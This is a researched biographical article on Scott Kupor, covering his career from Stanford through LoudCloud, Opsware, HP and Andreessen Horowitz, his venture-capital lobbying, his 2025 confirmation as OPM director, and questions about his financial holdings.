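# Scott Kupor: career from Stanford and LoudCloud to Andreessen Horowitz and the US Office of Personnel Management

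## Who is Scott Kupor, and what did he do before venture capital?

Scott Kupor is an American technology executive and venture capitalist who has directed the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, since July 14, 2025. For 16 years before that, he helped run Andreessen Horowitz (often written a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. He had worked for both men for most of the previous decade at LoudCloud, an early cloud computing company that became the software maker Opsware, and he joined Hewlett-Packard (HP) when it bought Opsware.

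Kupor's career draws interest mainly because it led to OPM. The agency rarely made news until early 2025, when it played a central part in the job cuts of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort under Elon Musk. Mathews (2025), in *He left Andreessen Horowitz to help Trump downsize the government*, treated Kupor's arrival as a test of whether a level-headed manager can make deep cuts produce a more efficient government or is "nicer packaging for a bad policy". Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Top HR Official on Remaking the Federal Workforce* (2025) called the job a tall order for someone who had never served in government. Kupor had already addressed that doubt at his confirmation hearing, where he argued that "the fundamentals of organizational design are largely the same" in companies, nonprofits and government (Senate Committee on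 Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nomination of Scott Kupor and Eric M. Ueland*, 2025). The largest organization he cited in support was a business of 1,300 people, from before his time in venture capital.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys stakes in young companies. The investors are called the fund's limited partners. The people who manage the fund take a share of its profits, commonly about a fifth, which is called carried interest. If a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, managers with a 20 percent share keep $40 million of the $200 million profit, and the limited partners get the other $160 million plus their original stake. In an interview that the podcast host Barry Ritholtz published as *Transcript* (2019), Kupor said that about half of a firm's investments lose money and another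 20 to 30 percent return only a little. The fund depends on the remaining 10 to 20 percent, which have to return 25, 50 or 100 times what it paid. Ritholtz cited a figure from Kupor's book that put average ten-year venture returns as of 2017 at 1.6 percentage points below the Nasdaq index. Kupor replied that the gap between good and bad performers can reach 35 or 40 points.

OPM's regular work is to set hiring and personnel rules for the civil service, which had about 2.4 million employees when Kupor took over, and to run their health and retirement benefits. Kupor writes on his OPM blog that there are roughly 2.8 million federal annuitants, and that staff have processed retirement papers for decades in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, some 230 feet underground. The director has less power over individual jobs than the agency's reputation in 2025 might suggest. As Kupor told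 the senators, OPM can give other agencies guidance, but only the agencies themselves can fire their people.

### Stanford, a lawsuit and two banks

Kupor grew up in Houston and studied public policy at Stanford University, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 1993 and a law degree in 1996. Mathews reported that as a student he worked at a policy institute on behalf of the Japanese government, and that he interned for Gail Wilensky, a health policy adviser in the George H. W. Bush administration. Kupor told her he had always thought he would do some kind of government service, but "life got in the way".

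While in law school, Kupor also helped sue Stanford over its speech rules. In 1990 the university had adopted the Grey Interpretation, a conduct rule that treated racial epithets and their equivalents as harassment when used face to face. Its drafters relied on the legal category of "fighting words", insults that the First Amendment does not protect. Nine students filed *Corry v. Stanford University* on May 2, 1994. Because the First Amendment restrains governments and Stanford is private, they sued under California's Leonard Law of 1992, which bars secular private colleges from punishing speech that the government could not punish. The *'So to Speak' podcast* (2017), from the free-speech organization FIRE, described the case as the first under that law. Rob Corry, a law student, represented himself and the other eight.

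The plaintiffs won on February 27, 1995, when the Santa Clara County Superior Court held that the rule was too broad and that it discriminated between viewpoints by forbidding only some fighting words. The court also upheld the Leonard Law, and this part of the ruling bothered Stanford's president most. In *Statement on Corry vs. Stanford University*, Casper (1995) argued that a private university should be free to set its own standards of civil discourse, but he decided against an appeal because of the money and time it would take. The university had never disciplined anyone under the rule.

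Kupor took part in the suit, but his role seems to have been modest. He told Mathews that he was one of the group that sued, and he mentioned it to illustrate his politics. He described himself as fiscally conservative and "probably a libertarian in many ways" on other issues. Mathews dates the suit to 1995, the year of the decision. Casper gives the number of plaintiffs but not their names, and FIRE names only Corry, who argued the case.

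After graduating, Kupor returned to Houston and clerked for a year for Judge Jerry E. Smith of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, one of the federal courts just below the Supreme Court. He had therefore worked for the government before 2025, though in the judicial branch. In *Born in the Bubble*, the first chapter of his book *Secrets of Sand Hill Road*, Kupor (2019) recalled the clerkship as a fine education with "zero relevance to my longer-term career".

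He went into investment banking instead. From 1997, he worked at Lehman Brothers, helping life sciences companies raise capital, make acquisitions and go public at a time when investors wanted technology and had little interest in life sciences. A friend had joined Credit Suisse First Boston, where Frank Quattrone, who had earlier led the stock market listings of Apple and Cisco, was building a technology practice. Kupor followed in 1999, according to the résumé on his Stanford GSB page, *Scott Kupor*. That date leaves little room for the "few years" he remembers spending there before his next offer, but it places him in technology banking at the peak of the dot-com boom.

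### LoudCloud

Kupor was finishing the stock market listing of a client, the software company E.piphany, when one of its marketing executives told him he was leaving to join a new startup, LoudCloud. Its founders included Horowitz and Andreessen, who was already famous for co-founding the browser company Netscape. Andreessen interviewed Kupor at a Denny's in Sunnyvale, California, and sketched on a napkin how LoudCloud would take over the computing world. Horowitz, wearing Oakland Raiders gear from his hat to his watch, met him at the office on a Saturday. Kupor accepted LoudCloud's offer, giving up a banker's pay for a small salary and stock options.

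Sources differ on whether Kupor joined the company in 1999 or 2000. *Born in the Bubble* puts the interviews in the fall of 1999, Business Insider also dates the executive's news to 1999, and Kupor told Ritholtz in 2019 that he was in his 20th year of working with the two founders. But the Stanford GSB résumé lists him at Credit Suisse First Boston until 2000 and at Opsware from 2000, and Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the confirmation hearing, also gave 2000. An agreement in late 1999 and a first day in early 2000 would fit all of these accounts, as well as the seven years Kupor says he spent at the company, but none of the documents states this.

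LoudCloud sold computing as a utility. Customers wrote their own applications, and LoudCloud supplied and ran the servers, databases and network underneath them. Kupor compares it to a wall socket, since nobody charging a phone needs to know how the electricity got there. Amazon Web Services later built a multibillion-dollar business on the same idea, and he thinks LoudCloud was about ten years too early.

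His first title at LoudCloud was business development manager. By his account, this was a polite way of saying that a former banker might have some useful skills, but nobody yet knew which. He became vice president of financial planning and led the company's private fundraising, which was easy at first. LoudCloud raised nearly $60 million in debt and equity in its first few months and another $120 million, at a valuation above $800 million, within its first year. It had more than 600 employees before its second anniversary.

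LoudCloud ran into trouble because it paid for data center space and equipment up front and expected to earn the money back as customers signed up. Its first customers were mostly other startups, which wanted to write software and leave the machines to someone else. When the bubble burst in 2000, those startups ran out of money and closed. LoudCloud's infrastructure costs did not fall as it lost customers.

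By early 2001 venture investors had nearly stopped investing. Buyout firms would still invest, but at a much lower valuation and in return for control of the company. LoudCloud went public in March 2001 because the stock market was the cheapest source of capital left, and Kupor led the listing. The company had planned to sell shares at $10 to $12 but got $6, and the proceeds kept it in business. The Nasdaq had fallen from about 5,000 to about 2,000 in a year, and the fund managers Kupor met on the sales tour looked at him and his colleagues, he writes, "as if we had three heads". *Born in the Bubble* reports fewer than 20 technology listings in 2001, against nearly 500 the year before, though Kupor remembered only two when he talked to Ritholtz.

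By his own account, he learned mostly about cash and timing from this. A startup has to survive long enough for its luck to change, and an idea that fails in a small market can work once the market has grown. The chapter describes those years almost entirely in these terms.

LoudCloud had to lay off many employees, and Kupor later drew on that experience when asked about morale in the federal workforce. In Axios' *Trump's OPM director* (2025), he said Horowitz had taught him at the time that the company had broken trust both with the people who left and with those who stayed. A few weeks earlier, in *Right-Sizing with Purpose*, Kupor (2025) had written much the same about OPM, which was about to lose around a third of its staff. He called eliminating jobs "a fundamental breaking of trust" and added that the people affected had done exactly what the organization asked of them.

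He draws practical advice from it. Leaders should explain why they are cutting jobs, because otherwise, he told the senators, employees make up their own explanations, which often take them to "very dark places". They should also treat the people who leave with respect, partly because everyone who stays is watching. This advice is sensible, but it covers only how to conduct a layoff, not how many people to cut or which ones. He also made these remarks more than 20 years after the event, while defending a much larger set of cuts, so they are better evidence of how he wants to manage than of how LoudCloud treated its staff.

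### Opsware and Hewlett-Packard

Going public gave LoudCloud more time but did not fix its hosting business. In 2002 it sold most of its operations to Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a large computer services company, and became a software company. Its product was Opsware, short for "operations software", a program its engineers had written for their own use to automate managing thousands of servers and other devices. The company took the same name. EDS got a license to the program, while Opsware kept the intellectual property and could sell the software to other large companies.

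The restart was awkward because Opsware was in effect a new business that was already publicly traded. Its share price fell as low as 34 cents. Kupor stayed and held several roles. As vice president of corporate development, he carried out the company's acquisitions. He also set up its Asia-Pacific operations and ran some of the engineering teams. He finished as senior vice president of customer solutions, in charge worldwide of customer support, professional services and the engineers who helped sell the product. By 2007 the former banker had several years of experience in operating management. That experience is rarer among venture capitalists than one might think, and it is probably much of what Andreessen and Horowitz later wanted him for.

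HP bought Opsware that year. Stanford Law School's *Scott Kupor*, a conference biography, gives the price as $1.6 billion, while his book gives $1.65 billion. Kupor and an HP executive ran the integration of the two companies. They had to decide who would have which job, how to join the computer systems and what to tell customers. HP had detailed playbooks for all this. Kupor told Ritholtz in 2019 that HP was very good at the systems but paid too little attention to the people, who above all wanted to know whether they had a job, what it was and where to turn up on the first day. He said this well before he had any federal layoffs to explain, so his concern with telling employees where they stand predates his work in Washington.

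HP wanted Opsware in order to grow, and Kupor contrasted the deal with takeovers in which the buyer dismisses half the staff to free up cash. Some people in departments such as finance did jobs that HP already had staff for, but nearly everyone in product, engineering and sales could stay, and most did.

HP then gave him its global software support business, which had revenue of about $1 billion a year within a software division of about $4 billion. He told the Senate committee that the business had 1,300 people, while *Born in the Bubble* says 1,500, spread across every major market. It was the largest organization he ran before 2025. OPM had roughly twice as many employees before that year's cuts, based on his statement that 1,000 departures made up about a third of its staff.

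He left HP in 2009. In career talks at LoudCloud and Opsware, he had told Andreessen and Horowitz that investing in startups might be fun someday, but he hadn't imagined that they would start their own firm. When they did, he was the first person they hired. Horowitz, who is not a neutral source, told Mathews that they chose him because "he is the best executive that we've worked with".

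## What did he do at Andreessen Horowitz, and what did he argue for in Washington?

Kupor ran the business side of Andreessen Horowitz while its other partners chose most of the investments. Stanford GSB lists him as managing partner from 2009, responsible for all the firm's operations. Most companies would call someone in that role a chief operating officer, although in 2017 he introduced himself to a federal advisory committee as "CEO and Managing Partner".

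Older kinds of venture firms, with a few investors and their assistants, hardly needed someone in Kupor's role. Andreessen and Horowitz hired a large staff to help the startups they backed, including recruiters, marketers and people who introduced founders to corporate customers. In *Statement of Scott Kupor* (2016), his written testimony to the Senate Small Business Committee, Kupor said that "writing the check is the easy part". The harder work was then helping a young company find executives or an established business willing to try its product. He expected the firm to support a company for five to ten years, or longer.

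Someone had to hire these people and keep their cost within the firm's income. A venture firm pays its staff mostly from an annual fee, commonly about 2 percent of the money it manages. The limited partners owe this fee whether or not the investments do well. At that rate, a $300 million fund brings in $6 million a year, too little to pay for many recruiters in Silicon Valley. A firm that sells itself on services therefore has to keep raising money, which gives it more to manage.

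Kupor told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2025 that Andreessen Horowitz had started with three people and one fund of $300 million, and that it now employed over 600 people and managed $45 billion. Most of the growth in assets came after January 2018, when he gave the firm's size as $7 billion, up from $6 billion in July 2016. According to Penguin's author page, the firm had 150 employees when its assets had passed $7 billion. All these figures come from Kupor, the firm or biographies of him, and they measure how much money the firm attracted rather than how well it invested.

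As the firm grew, Kupor began picking investments himself, after years of running the organization that supported the people who picked them. The National Association of Corporate Directors, in a biography from when the firm managed more than $30 billion, calls him an investing partner for growth-stage companies in biology and health care. Growth-stage companies already have revenue and want money to expand. He also managed investor relations, which at a venture firm means dealing with the limited partners. By then he sat on six boards, including those of Cedar, Headway and the software company SnapLogic.

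### *Secrets of Sand Hill Road*

Kupor's 2019 book, *Secrets of Sand Hill Road*, is named after the road in Menlo Park, California, where many venture firms have their offices. It is a guide for founders, and its main argument is that they should understand how venture investors make money before accepting an investment. Investors' incentives affect which companies they back, what terms they ask for and how they behave on a board years later.

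A venture fund's most important incentive is to find the rare company that returns many times the investment, because that company can supply nearly all the profit. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. By the proportions Kupor gave Ritholtz, ten lose money, six roughly break even and the other four must supply the profit. Say the ten are worthless, three of the four return five times the investment, and one returns 50 times. The fund gets $30 million from the six, $75 million from the three and $250 million from the one, or $355 million in all. If that last company had failed too, the fund would have received $105 million and barely broken even.

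A fund can therefore survive many failures as long as it backs an exceptional company. A sound business that might triple in value has little to offer such an investor, and its founder would probably do better with a loan. This dependence on a few big successes explains much of what Kupor asked for in Washington: more founders, more money for them and an easier way to sell shares in the few companies that succeed.

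### Immigrant founders

He did most of his policy work before 2025 through the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade and lobbying body. He was its chair-elect when he testified in July 2016 and its chairman in 2017 and 2018. His 2016 statement covered taxes, stock market listings, immigration, regulation, government purchasing and research funding.

On immigration, Kupor backed the Startup Visa, part of a bill by Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner. It would have created 75,000 visas for entrepreneurs who started a business, employed at least two people full-time and invested or raised at least $100,000. He also wanted legal status for immigrants who earned advanced degrees at American universities. Kupor argued that venture investors often back a team more than a product, and that other countries were competing for the same people. He told the senators about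 a founder in the firm's portfolio who had escaped communist Romania by swimming across the Danube. The man drove a taxi in New York for several years before starting a software company that SAP later bought.

The story is good, but it is weak evidence about the typical applicant, and many businesses that no venture fund would back would have met the threshold of two employees and $100,000. Opponents of larger visa programs also worry that American workers would face more competition. Congress did not pass the bill.

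The Obama administration tried something similar by regulation in January 2017, with a rule that let some foreign founders stay in the country temporarily. The rule relied on parole, a power to admit people without a visa. The incoming Trump administration wanted to limit parole to individual cases of humanitarian need or significant public benefit, and it delayed the rule. The NVCA, which Kupor chaired, sued in September 2017. That December a federal judge ruled in its favor in *National Venture Capital Association v. Duke*, finding that the government had skipped the public comment the law requires.

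### Why fewer companies go public

Kupor made his most detailed policy argument in June 2017, before the Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The firm later posted the text as *On Capital Formation, Smaller Companies, and IPOs* (2019). An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. The United States had averaged about 300 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000, and 108 a year from 2001 to 2016. The median age of companies at listing had also risen, from about 6.5 years to at least 10.5.

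He argued that this hurt ordinary investors, who can rarely buy shares in private companies. Microsoft went public in 1986 at a value of $350 million and was worth more than $500 billion when he spoke, so someone who had held the shares throughout had made over 1,400 times their money. Facebook listed at around $100 billion and had made investors about 4.5 times their money. To match Microsoft or Amazon, it would have had to reach $100 trillion, more than the value of all the world's listed shares. The comparison is partly unfair because it uses some of the most successful listings in history, and nobody buying in 1986 knew which company would do as well as Microsoft. But it does show that private investors collect the early gains when a company stays private, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of those investors in Facebook.

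Kupor mostly blamed the way small stocks trade. Dealers earn the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell a share. Changes in market rules had narrowed that gap, which saves investors money on heavily traded shares but leaves dealers almost no reason to handle the others. That income also used to pay for analysts' research. By his figures, the average small company had two analysts covering it, the average large company had 12, and 29 percent of small companies had none. A company that expects its shares to be hard to trade will wait until it is bigger before listing.

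He also blamed shareholders who want quick results, and compliance costs, which weigh more on a small company than on IBM. His proposals included:

- wider price steps for small stocks, so that dealers earn more on each trade
- subsidies for research and for dealers in small stocks
- fewer trading venues for newly listed small companies, at least for a time
- higher limits on how much of a new company a diversified mutual fund may hold
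- more votes for shareholders who keep their shares longer

Kupor disclosed that his firm had invested in a new company exploring the last of these ideas. Venture funds also stood to benefit from the others, since they need buyers for their shares, but he said he did not want to weaken investor protection.

Some researchers instead attribute the decline to the growing advantages of size. They think a small company now does better by selling itself to a large one than by going public and competing alone. Kupor replied that if this were the main cause, venture funding of new companies should have slowed, but it had grown. I don't think that settles the matter, because a venture fund can profit from a sale as well as from a listing.

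 Investors may have kept funding startups precisely because large companies were paying well for them.

The SEC was already testing wider price steps when Kupor spoke, and he asked it to continue the test. Trading costs rose for investors in the affected shares, and the SEC let the test end in 2018 without making the change permanent.

### Foreign money in American startups

Kupor had more success on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign deals for national security risks. Until 2018 it reviewed deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American business. In November 2017 Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which would have CFIUS also review minority stakes in companies with critical technology. The bill exempted passive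 investors but defined them narrowly.

Kupor testified on the bill for the NVCA on January 18, 2018. In *Written Testimony of Scott Kupor* (2018), he supported the bill's aim and asked Congress for three main changes. He wanted the bill to state that an American venture fund does not become foreign because some of its limited partners are. He also wanted it to exempt small stakes that foreign companies buy directly in startups, and to let CFIUS exempt friendly countries beyond those with a mutual defense treaty.

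He based his case for the first change on how a fund works. Limited partners have no say in which companies the fund invests in, and they mostly receive financial reports. The fund's managers usually sit on the startups' boards and owe those companies confidentiality. They would also damage their own investment if they leaked a startup's technology. A fund lasts about ten years and invests mostly in companies that do not exist when it raises its money, so it could not tell CFIUS in advance whether it would ever invest in a critical technology.

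The problem for direct investors was how long a CFIUS review could take. Kupor described a startup that sells 20 percent of itself for $50 million, with a foreign company paying $12.5 million of that for a 5 percent stake. Investors often settle such rounds in weeks or days, but lawyers had told him that CFIUS clearance could take four months or more, so a startup in a hurry would leave the foreign investor out.

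He also thought the Chinese presence was smaller than people feared. Of 8,076 venture deals in the United States in 2017, 260 included at least one Chinese investor. Those rounds were worth $9.3 billion, but that total included other investors' money, and he put the Chinese share at well under half. He estimated that Chinese investors supplied less than 5 percent of the money in American venture funds, but made clear that this was a practitioner's guess, because funds rarely disclose their limited partners. The 260 rounds were 3 percent of deals but 11 percent of the money, so the deal count supports his case slightly better than the dollar total does.

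The opposing witnesses and senators cared less about the totals than about particular technologies. The Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *CFIUS Reform* (2019), records Cornyn's argument that China had "weaponized" investment and used minority stakes in young companies to obtain trade secrets and key staff. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese industrial espionage, cited the AI company Neurala as one of several that had early Pentagon funding and took Chinese money in later rounds. He also argued that no company in China can refuse its government access to technology. Kupor had relied on the point that most of the Chinese investors were private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but this mattered little if Mulvenon was right.

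Senator Brian Schatz asked Kupor how CFIUS should treat a startup whose product might one day have military uses. Kupor said he wished he had "a more definitive answer", but that nobody can tell whether a product will have such uses until three to five years into a company's life, when the company has already taken much of its investment. He meant this as a reason not to cut off early money, though it is also a reason to worry about who provides it. When Senator Doug Jones asked whether CFIUS had already scared off any deals, Kupor said he knew of none in venture capital.

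President Trump signed the law in August 2018, according to Skadden's *Governance Implications of CFIUS Reform for US Investment Funds With Foreign Investors* (2018). NVCA's *Foreign Investment Bill and its Impact on the VC and Startup Ecosystem*, which the association published just before passage, sets out what had changed. CFIUS can now review a foreign stake of any size in a critical technology company if the investor gets one of three things:

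- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- a part in the company's major decisions, other than by voting shares

Investors who invest through a fund can qualify as passive, and receiving ordinary financial reports no longer counts against them. Kupor did not get an exemption based on size, but the 5 percent investor in his example would avoid review as long as it had no board role and no access to technical information. Congress left open how to treat investors from different countries, telling CFIUS to write criteria for categories of foreign investors.

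The industry clearly influenced the result. A law firm's note on JD Supra attributes the exemptions for funds to "sustained industry engagement", and that March NVCA (2018) told members it had put significant resources into lobbying on the bill. Kupor's testimony was the most visible part of that campaign, though its effect on the votes and the bill's text is unknown.

### Technology, cryptocurrency and AI

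Kupor said in 2016 that heavy regulation protects large companies, which have the staff to deal with it, but can be "the death knell" for a startup. His example was Austin, Texas, where he blamed the regulatory environment for forcing out Uber and Lyft, though his firm had backed only Lyft. The city, which wanted fingerprint checks on drivers, disagreed. That May, voters refused to drop the checks, and the companies chose to leave. They returned in 2017, after the state legislature overrode the city's rules.

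He did not apply this view to cryptocurrency in his prepared testimony of 2016, 2017 or 2018. He touched on the subject only in January 2018, when he named the exchange Coinbase among his firm's investments. Andreessen Horowitz later lobbied hard for new laws written for digital assets, opposing regulators who held that existing securities law already covered most of them, but the firm's lobbying is not evidence of his own position.

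At the January 2018 hearing, the committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, asked about China's progress in AI. Kupor answered that "a major technological race" was under way, particularly in that field, and concluded that America should welcome foreign capital so that the technology would develop there. He later agreed with Senator Elizabeth Warren that the government should spend more on research. He did not address whether or how to regulate AI itself in either answer, and his three prepared statements contain no proposal on it.

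His colleagues were much more outspoken about AI. In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay of almost 7,000 words that called for faster development and, as Fortune (2023) reported, dismissed the case for guardrails as an "irrational" moral panic. Martin Casado, a general partner, spoke for the firm when it wrote to President Biden about his executive order on AI, and said in an article carried by the Press Herald that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic did not represent most people in the industry. Around the start of 2025 the firm urged lawmakers to regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed, arguing that rules for models would hurt startups. Kupor had made a similar argument about regulation in general in 2016, and he may well have agreed. But his name is not on *AI for Startups* (2024), a joint statement by the firm's founders, Horowitz and Andreessen, and Microsoft's leaders,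 Satya Nadella and Brad Smith.

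## How did he come to lead OPM, and what became of his financial interests?

Kupor volunteered for government service in 2024, telling Andreessen and Horowitz that he was willing to serve if Donald Trump won the election. The offer led to an approach to Howard Lutnick, the Wall Street executive who co-chaired Trump's transition team and later became commerce secretary, and to an interview at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Trump announced the nomination on December 22, 2024.

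Kupor had real management experience, but his firm's connections to Trump, which most managers with similar experience lack, clearly helped. Both founders had publicly supported Trump and given money to his campaign, and Andreessen spent a good deal of time at Mar-a-Lago after the election (Mathews, 2025, *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards*). Sriram Krishnan, who had also worked at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

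### The confirmation hearing

Kupor told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on April 3, 2025, that he wanted the job for two reasons. The first was the national debt, which stood at $36 trillion and was growing by about $2 trillion a year. The second was his wish to make the federal workforce "the envy of the world" by rewarding merit and sensible risks instead of long service and caution.

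OPM can do much more about the second than the first. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that pay and benefits for all civilian employees cost about $271 billion in 2022, so the government would still have run most of that deficit without any civilian employees.

Kupor's main evidence that the workforce needed fixing was its performance ratings. Managers rated 69 percent of federal employees above average and only 0.4 percent below it, which he said "defies logic". When Senator Bernie Moreno, a former business owner, asked whether he had ever seen a company with ratings like these, Kupor said he had never seen a successful one. He argued that the system was unfair to the best employees because it spread their rewards across everyone else.

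The comparison with an average is a little loose, because federal managers rate employees against written standards for their jobs, and most employees could exceed those standards. But the low figure is hard to defend. It would mean that only about one employee in 250 does poor work, which few large organizations could truthfully claim.

The Democrats mostly asked about earlier firings. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused OPM and the White House budget office of leading the dismissal of tens of thousands of probationary employees, who are new to their posts and have fewer protections. He asked Kupor whether a business would fire people it had just promoted for outstanding work. Kupor declined to judge decisions made before his time and said restructuring needs transparency and respect for the people involved. When pressed on whether he would dismiss everyone in an office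 the business needed, he said he would first work out which functions were critical. Peters replied, "So basically you would think about it before you did it", and added that the administration had not.

Maggie Hassan asked Kupor whether he would fire a veteran at the Department of Veterans Affairs if Elon Musk or the White House aide Stephen Miller disliked something the veteran had posted online. Kupor answered that OPM could only give guidance and that agencies did the firing. He is right about the law, but OPM can still start a mass firing if agencies treat its guidance as an order. Three weeks before the hearing, Judge William Alsup had ordered six departments to reinstate probationary workers because he found that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to fire them. The Supreme Court put his order on hold five days after the hearing, without deciding whether the firings were legal.

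Senators repeatedly raised data privacy. Chinese hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of people from OPM a decade earlier, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former Pentagon official, told Kupor that hers were among them. She wanted an assurance that he would not let DOGE feed such data into AI software for purposes that people had never agreed to. He promised that nobody without authorization would get into OPM's systems while he ran it, but DOGE's staff worked for the administration, which could authorize them. Slotkin said she was still looking for "a little bit of backbone". Kupor told another senator that a full review of data protection would be one of his first acts.

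He also made only limited commitments on independent oversight. Trump had dismissed OPM's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, in January, and the acting replacement was examining DOGE's access to personal data. Kupor told Hassan that he would let that inquiry proceed. When she asked him to keep politics out of all the inspector general's work, he promised only to do what the law required to protect data. Hassan said this was not the answer she was looking for. The inspector general's office later received a complaint about Kupor.

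Ruben Gallego made the most direct case against bringing in a venture capitalist. He said that cutting first and asking questions later might work in venture capital, but "when you break things in government, people die", citing veterans who call a crisis line and retirees waiting for Social Security. The objection has force because one big success can cover a venture fund's failures, but good work elsewhere in government can't make up for an unanswered crisis line.

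But Kupor had told the committee that cuts should be "surgical", and he said OPM should ask agencies how they would keep critical services going with fewer people. His experience of layoffs also came from operating companies, not from managing a portfolio. Gallego's criticism applied better to what DOGE had done before Kupor arrived. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, defended the cuts, arguing that a business losing $2 trillion a year might have to let good people go too.

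Andy Kim asked about Musk's conflicts of interest. Musk had government contracts and access to government information, and was also campaigning. Kupor said he did not know exactly which restrictions applied to Musk, but that anyone who serves the government should follow all its rules. No senator asked about Kupor's investments at the hearing.

The committee approved him 7 to 4. The full Senate confirmed him 49 to 46 on July 9, more than three months after the hearing. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the only Republican to vote against him. An acting director ran OPM during the delay, and much of the year's upheaval took place before Kupor took the oath on July 14. The president of the NVCA praised his "real talent for scaling organizations", according to Stanford Law School's *Scott Kupor, JD ’96 (BA ’93), Receives Senate Confirmation*.

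### What he gave up and what he kept

A Senate-confirmed official has to disclose his finances and sign an ethics agreement, a letter listing the positions he will leave and the assets he will sell. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, reviews both.

In his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2025), Kupor listed $2.54 million in salary and bonus from Andreessen Horowitz and $300,000 for serving on the board of MIO Partners, an investment manager. His carried interest in Andreessen Horowitz's funds was worth much more. He reported its value in broad ranges, as the form allows, and the low ends add up to about $269 million. The true figure could be far higher, because for two of the funds he reported only that his share was worth more than $50 million.

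He resigned as the firm's managing partner and gave up his board seats, including those at the startups Formation Bio, Talkiatry, Pearl Health and Foursquare. He had already stepped down in December 2024 as a managing member of 32 of the firm's funds. According to Mathews, the ethics agreement let him remain a passive investor in "38 other funds". The word "other" is probably a mistake, because his disclosure report lists 38 Andreessen Horowitz funds in total, including the 32 he had helped manage. He seems to have kept his money in those funds after giving up his role in managing them.

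Mathews also reported that Kupor would forfeit any carried interest that had not vested by the time of his appointment. Carried interest vests as a person stays in the job, and someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part. Kupor's share of each fund vested over ten years, about 80 percent of it in the first five. By early 2025 he had earned 97 percent of his share in one older biotech fund but only 16 percent in the funds from April 2024.

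Kupor probably forfeited little or nothing. He wrote in his disclosure report that the firm had agreed to vest all his remaining carried interest when he left, before he entered government. The agreement covered 26 funds, and his share of the other six had apparently vested already, which would leave nothing for him to forfeit under his promise. The firm also agreed to pay him $305,000 in severance.

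The timing makes sense because federal law bars private employers from paying officials for their government work, so a departing executive has to settle such matters before starting. But the arrangement also left Kupor with a larger stake in his old firm's success when he joined OPM than if he had simply quit. He also had obligations to the funds, including a commitment of between $5 million and $25 million to one of them, payable on demand.

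He did have to sell many ordinary stocks. His *Periodic Transaction Report* (2025) lists 54 sales on August 27 and September 2, 2025, worth between $4 million and $8.9 million in total. The shares included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Lockheed Martin, as well as the two companies formed when HP, his former employer, split. For these sales, OGE issued certificates of divestiture, which let an official defer tax on the gains if the money goes into Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

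These steps were substantial by the administration's standards. Mathews contrasted them with the arrangement for Musk, who kept running his companies because he was a "special government employee", a status limited to 130 days.

### Robinhood

OGE did not ask Kupor to sell everything, and one of the stocks he kept caused trouble in 2026. In December 2025, OPM launched Tech Force, a program to bring technologists into government, with about 25 technology companies as partners. Kupor promoted it on the online show TBPN and named several of the partners, including Robinhood, which runs a stock-trading app. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, appeared alongside him in the press release.

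NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026) reported on July 30 that Kupor had owned Robinhood stock. He had sold shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million on June 18, when the share price closed at $108.15, up from a low of $65.16 in March. By late July, the price was mostly between $85 and $95.

He sold other shares that summer. In one *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026), Kupor listed two sales of Okta, which makes software for verifying identities, and he reported two more companies in another *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026) the next month:

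- Okta, June 18: $2 million to $10 million (NOTUS gives $3 million to $12 million)
- Samsara, July 14: $1 million to $5 million
- Omada, July 14: $500,000 to $1 million

With Robinhood, the total is at least $5.2 million, so the stocks he could keep may well have been worth more than those he had to sell. Andreessen Horowitz had backed all four companies before they went public. Venture funds often pay out profits in shares, and he may have acquired his that way.

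The good timing of the June sales looks bad, but Kupor may not have chosen it. NOTUS reported that he exercised options and sold the stock. His Okta form lists each sale with the note "Call Option Exercise", which could also mean that he had earlier sold someone else the right to buy his shares, and that the buyer decided when to use it. June 18 was the day that month's standard stock options expired, which fits either explanation.

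Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked OPM's inspector general on August 21 to investigate Kupor's work on Tech Force while he owned stock in one of its partners. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) does not accuse him of trading on inside information.

The main rule, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute that bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable group of them. Supervising the staff who handle the matter counts as taking part. Under OGE's guidance, the matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's interest. CREW also cited a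 regulation on impartiality, under which the test is whether a reasonable person would doubt that the official was acting in the public interest.

OPM's spokesperson, McLaurine Pinover, had already told NOTUS that Kupor went through a full review before his hearing and accepted every sale and recusal that OGE proposed. OGE had not suggested selling Robinhood or Okta, she said, because OPM had no financial relationship with either company. OGE declined to comment.

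Her answer explains why he still had the stock but does not address what he did later. OGE certified his disclosures on April 1, 2025, more than eight months before Tech Force began, so it could hardly have assessed the partnership. Section 208 also does not require a financial relationship between the agency and the company. As CREW pointed out, Kupor had acknowledged in his ethics agreement that he would still have to stay out of matters affecting any assets he kept.

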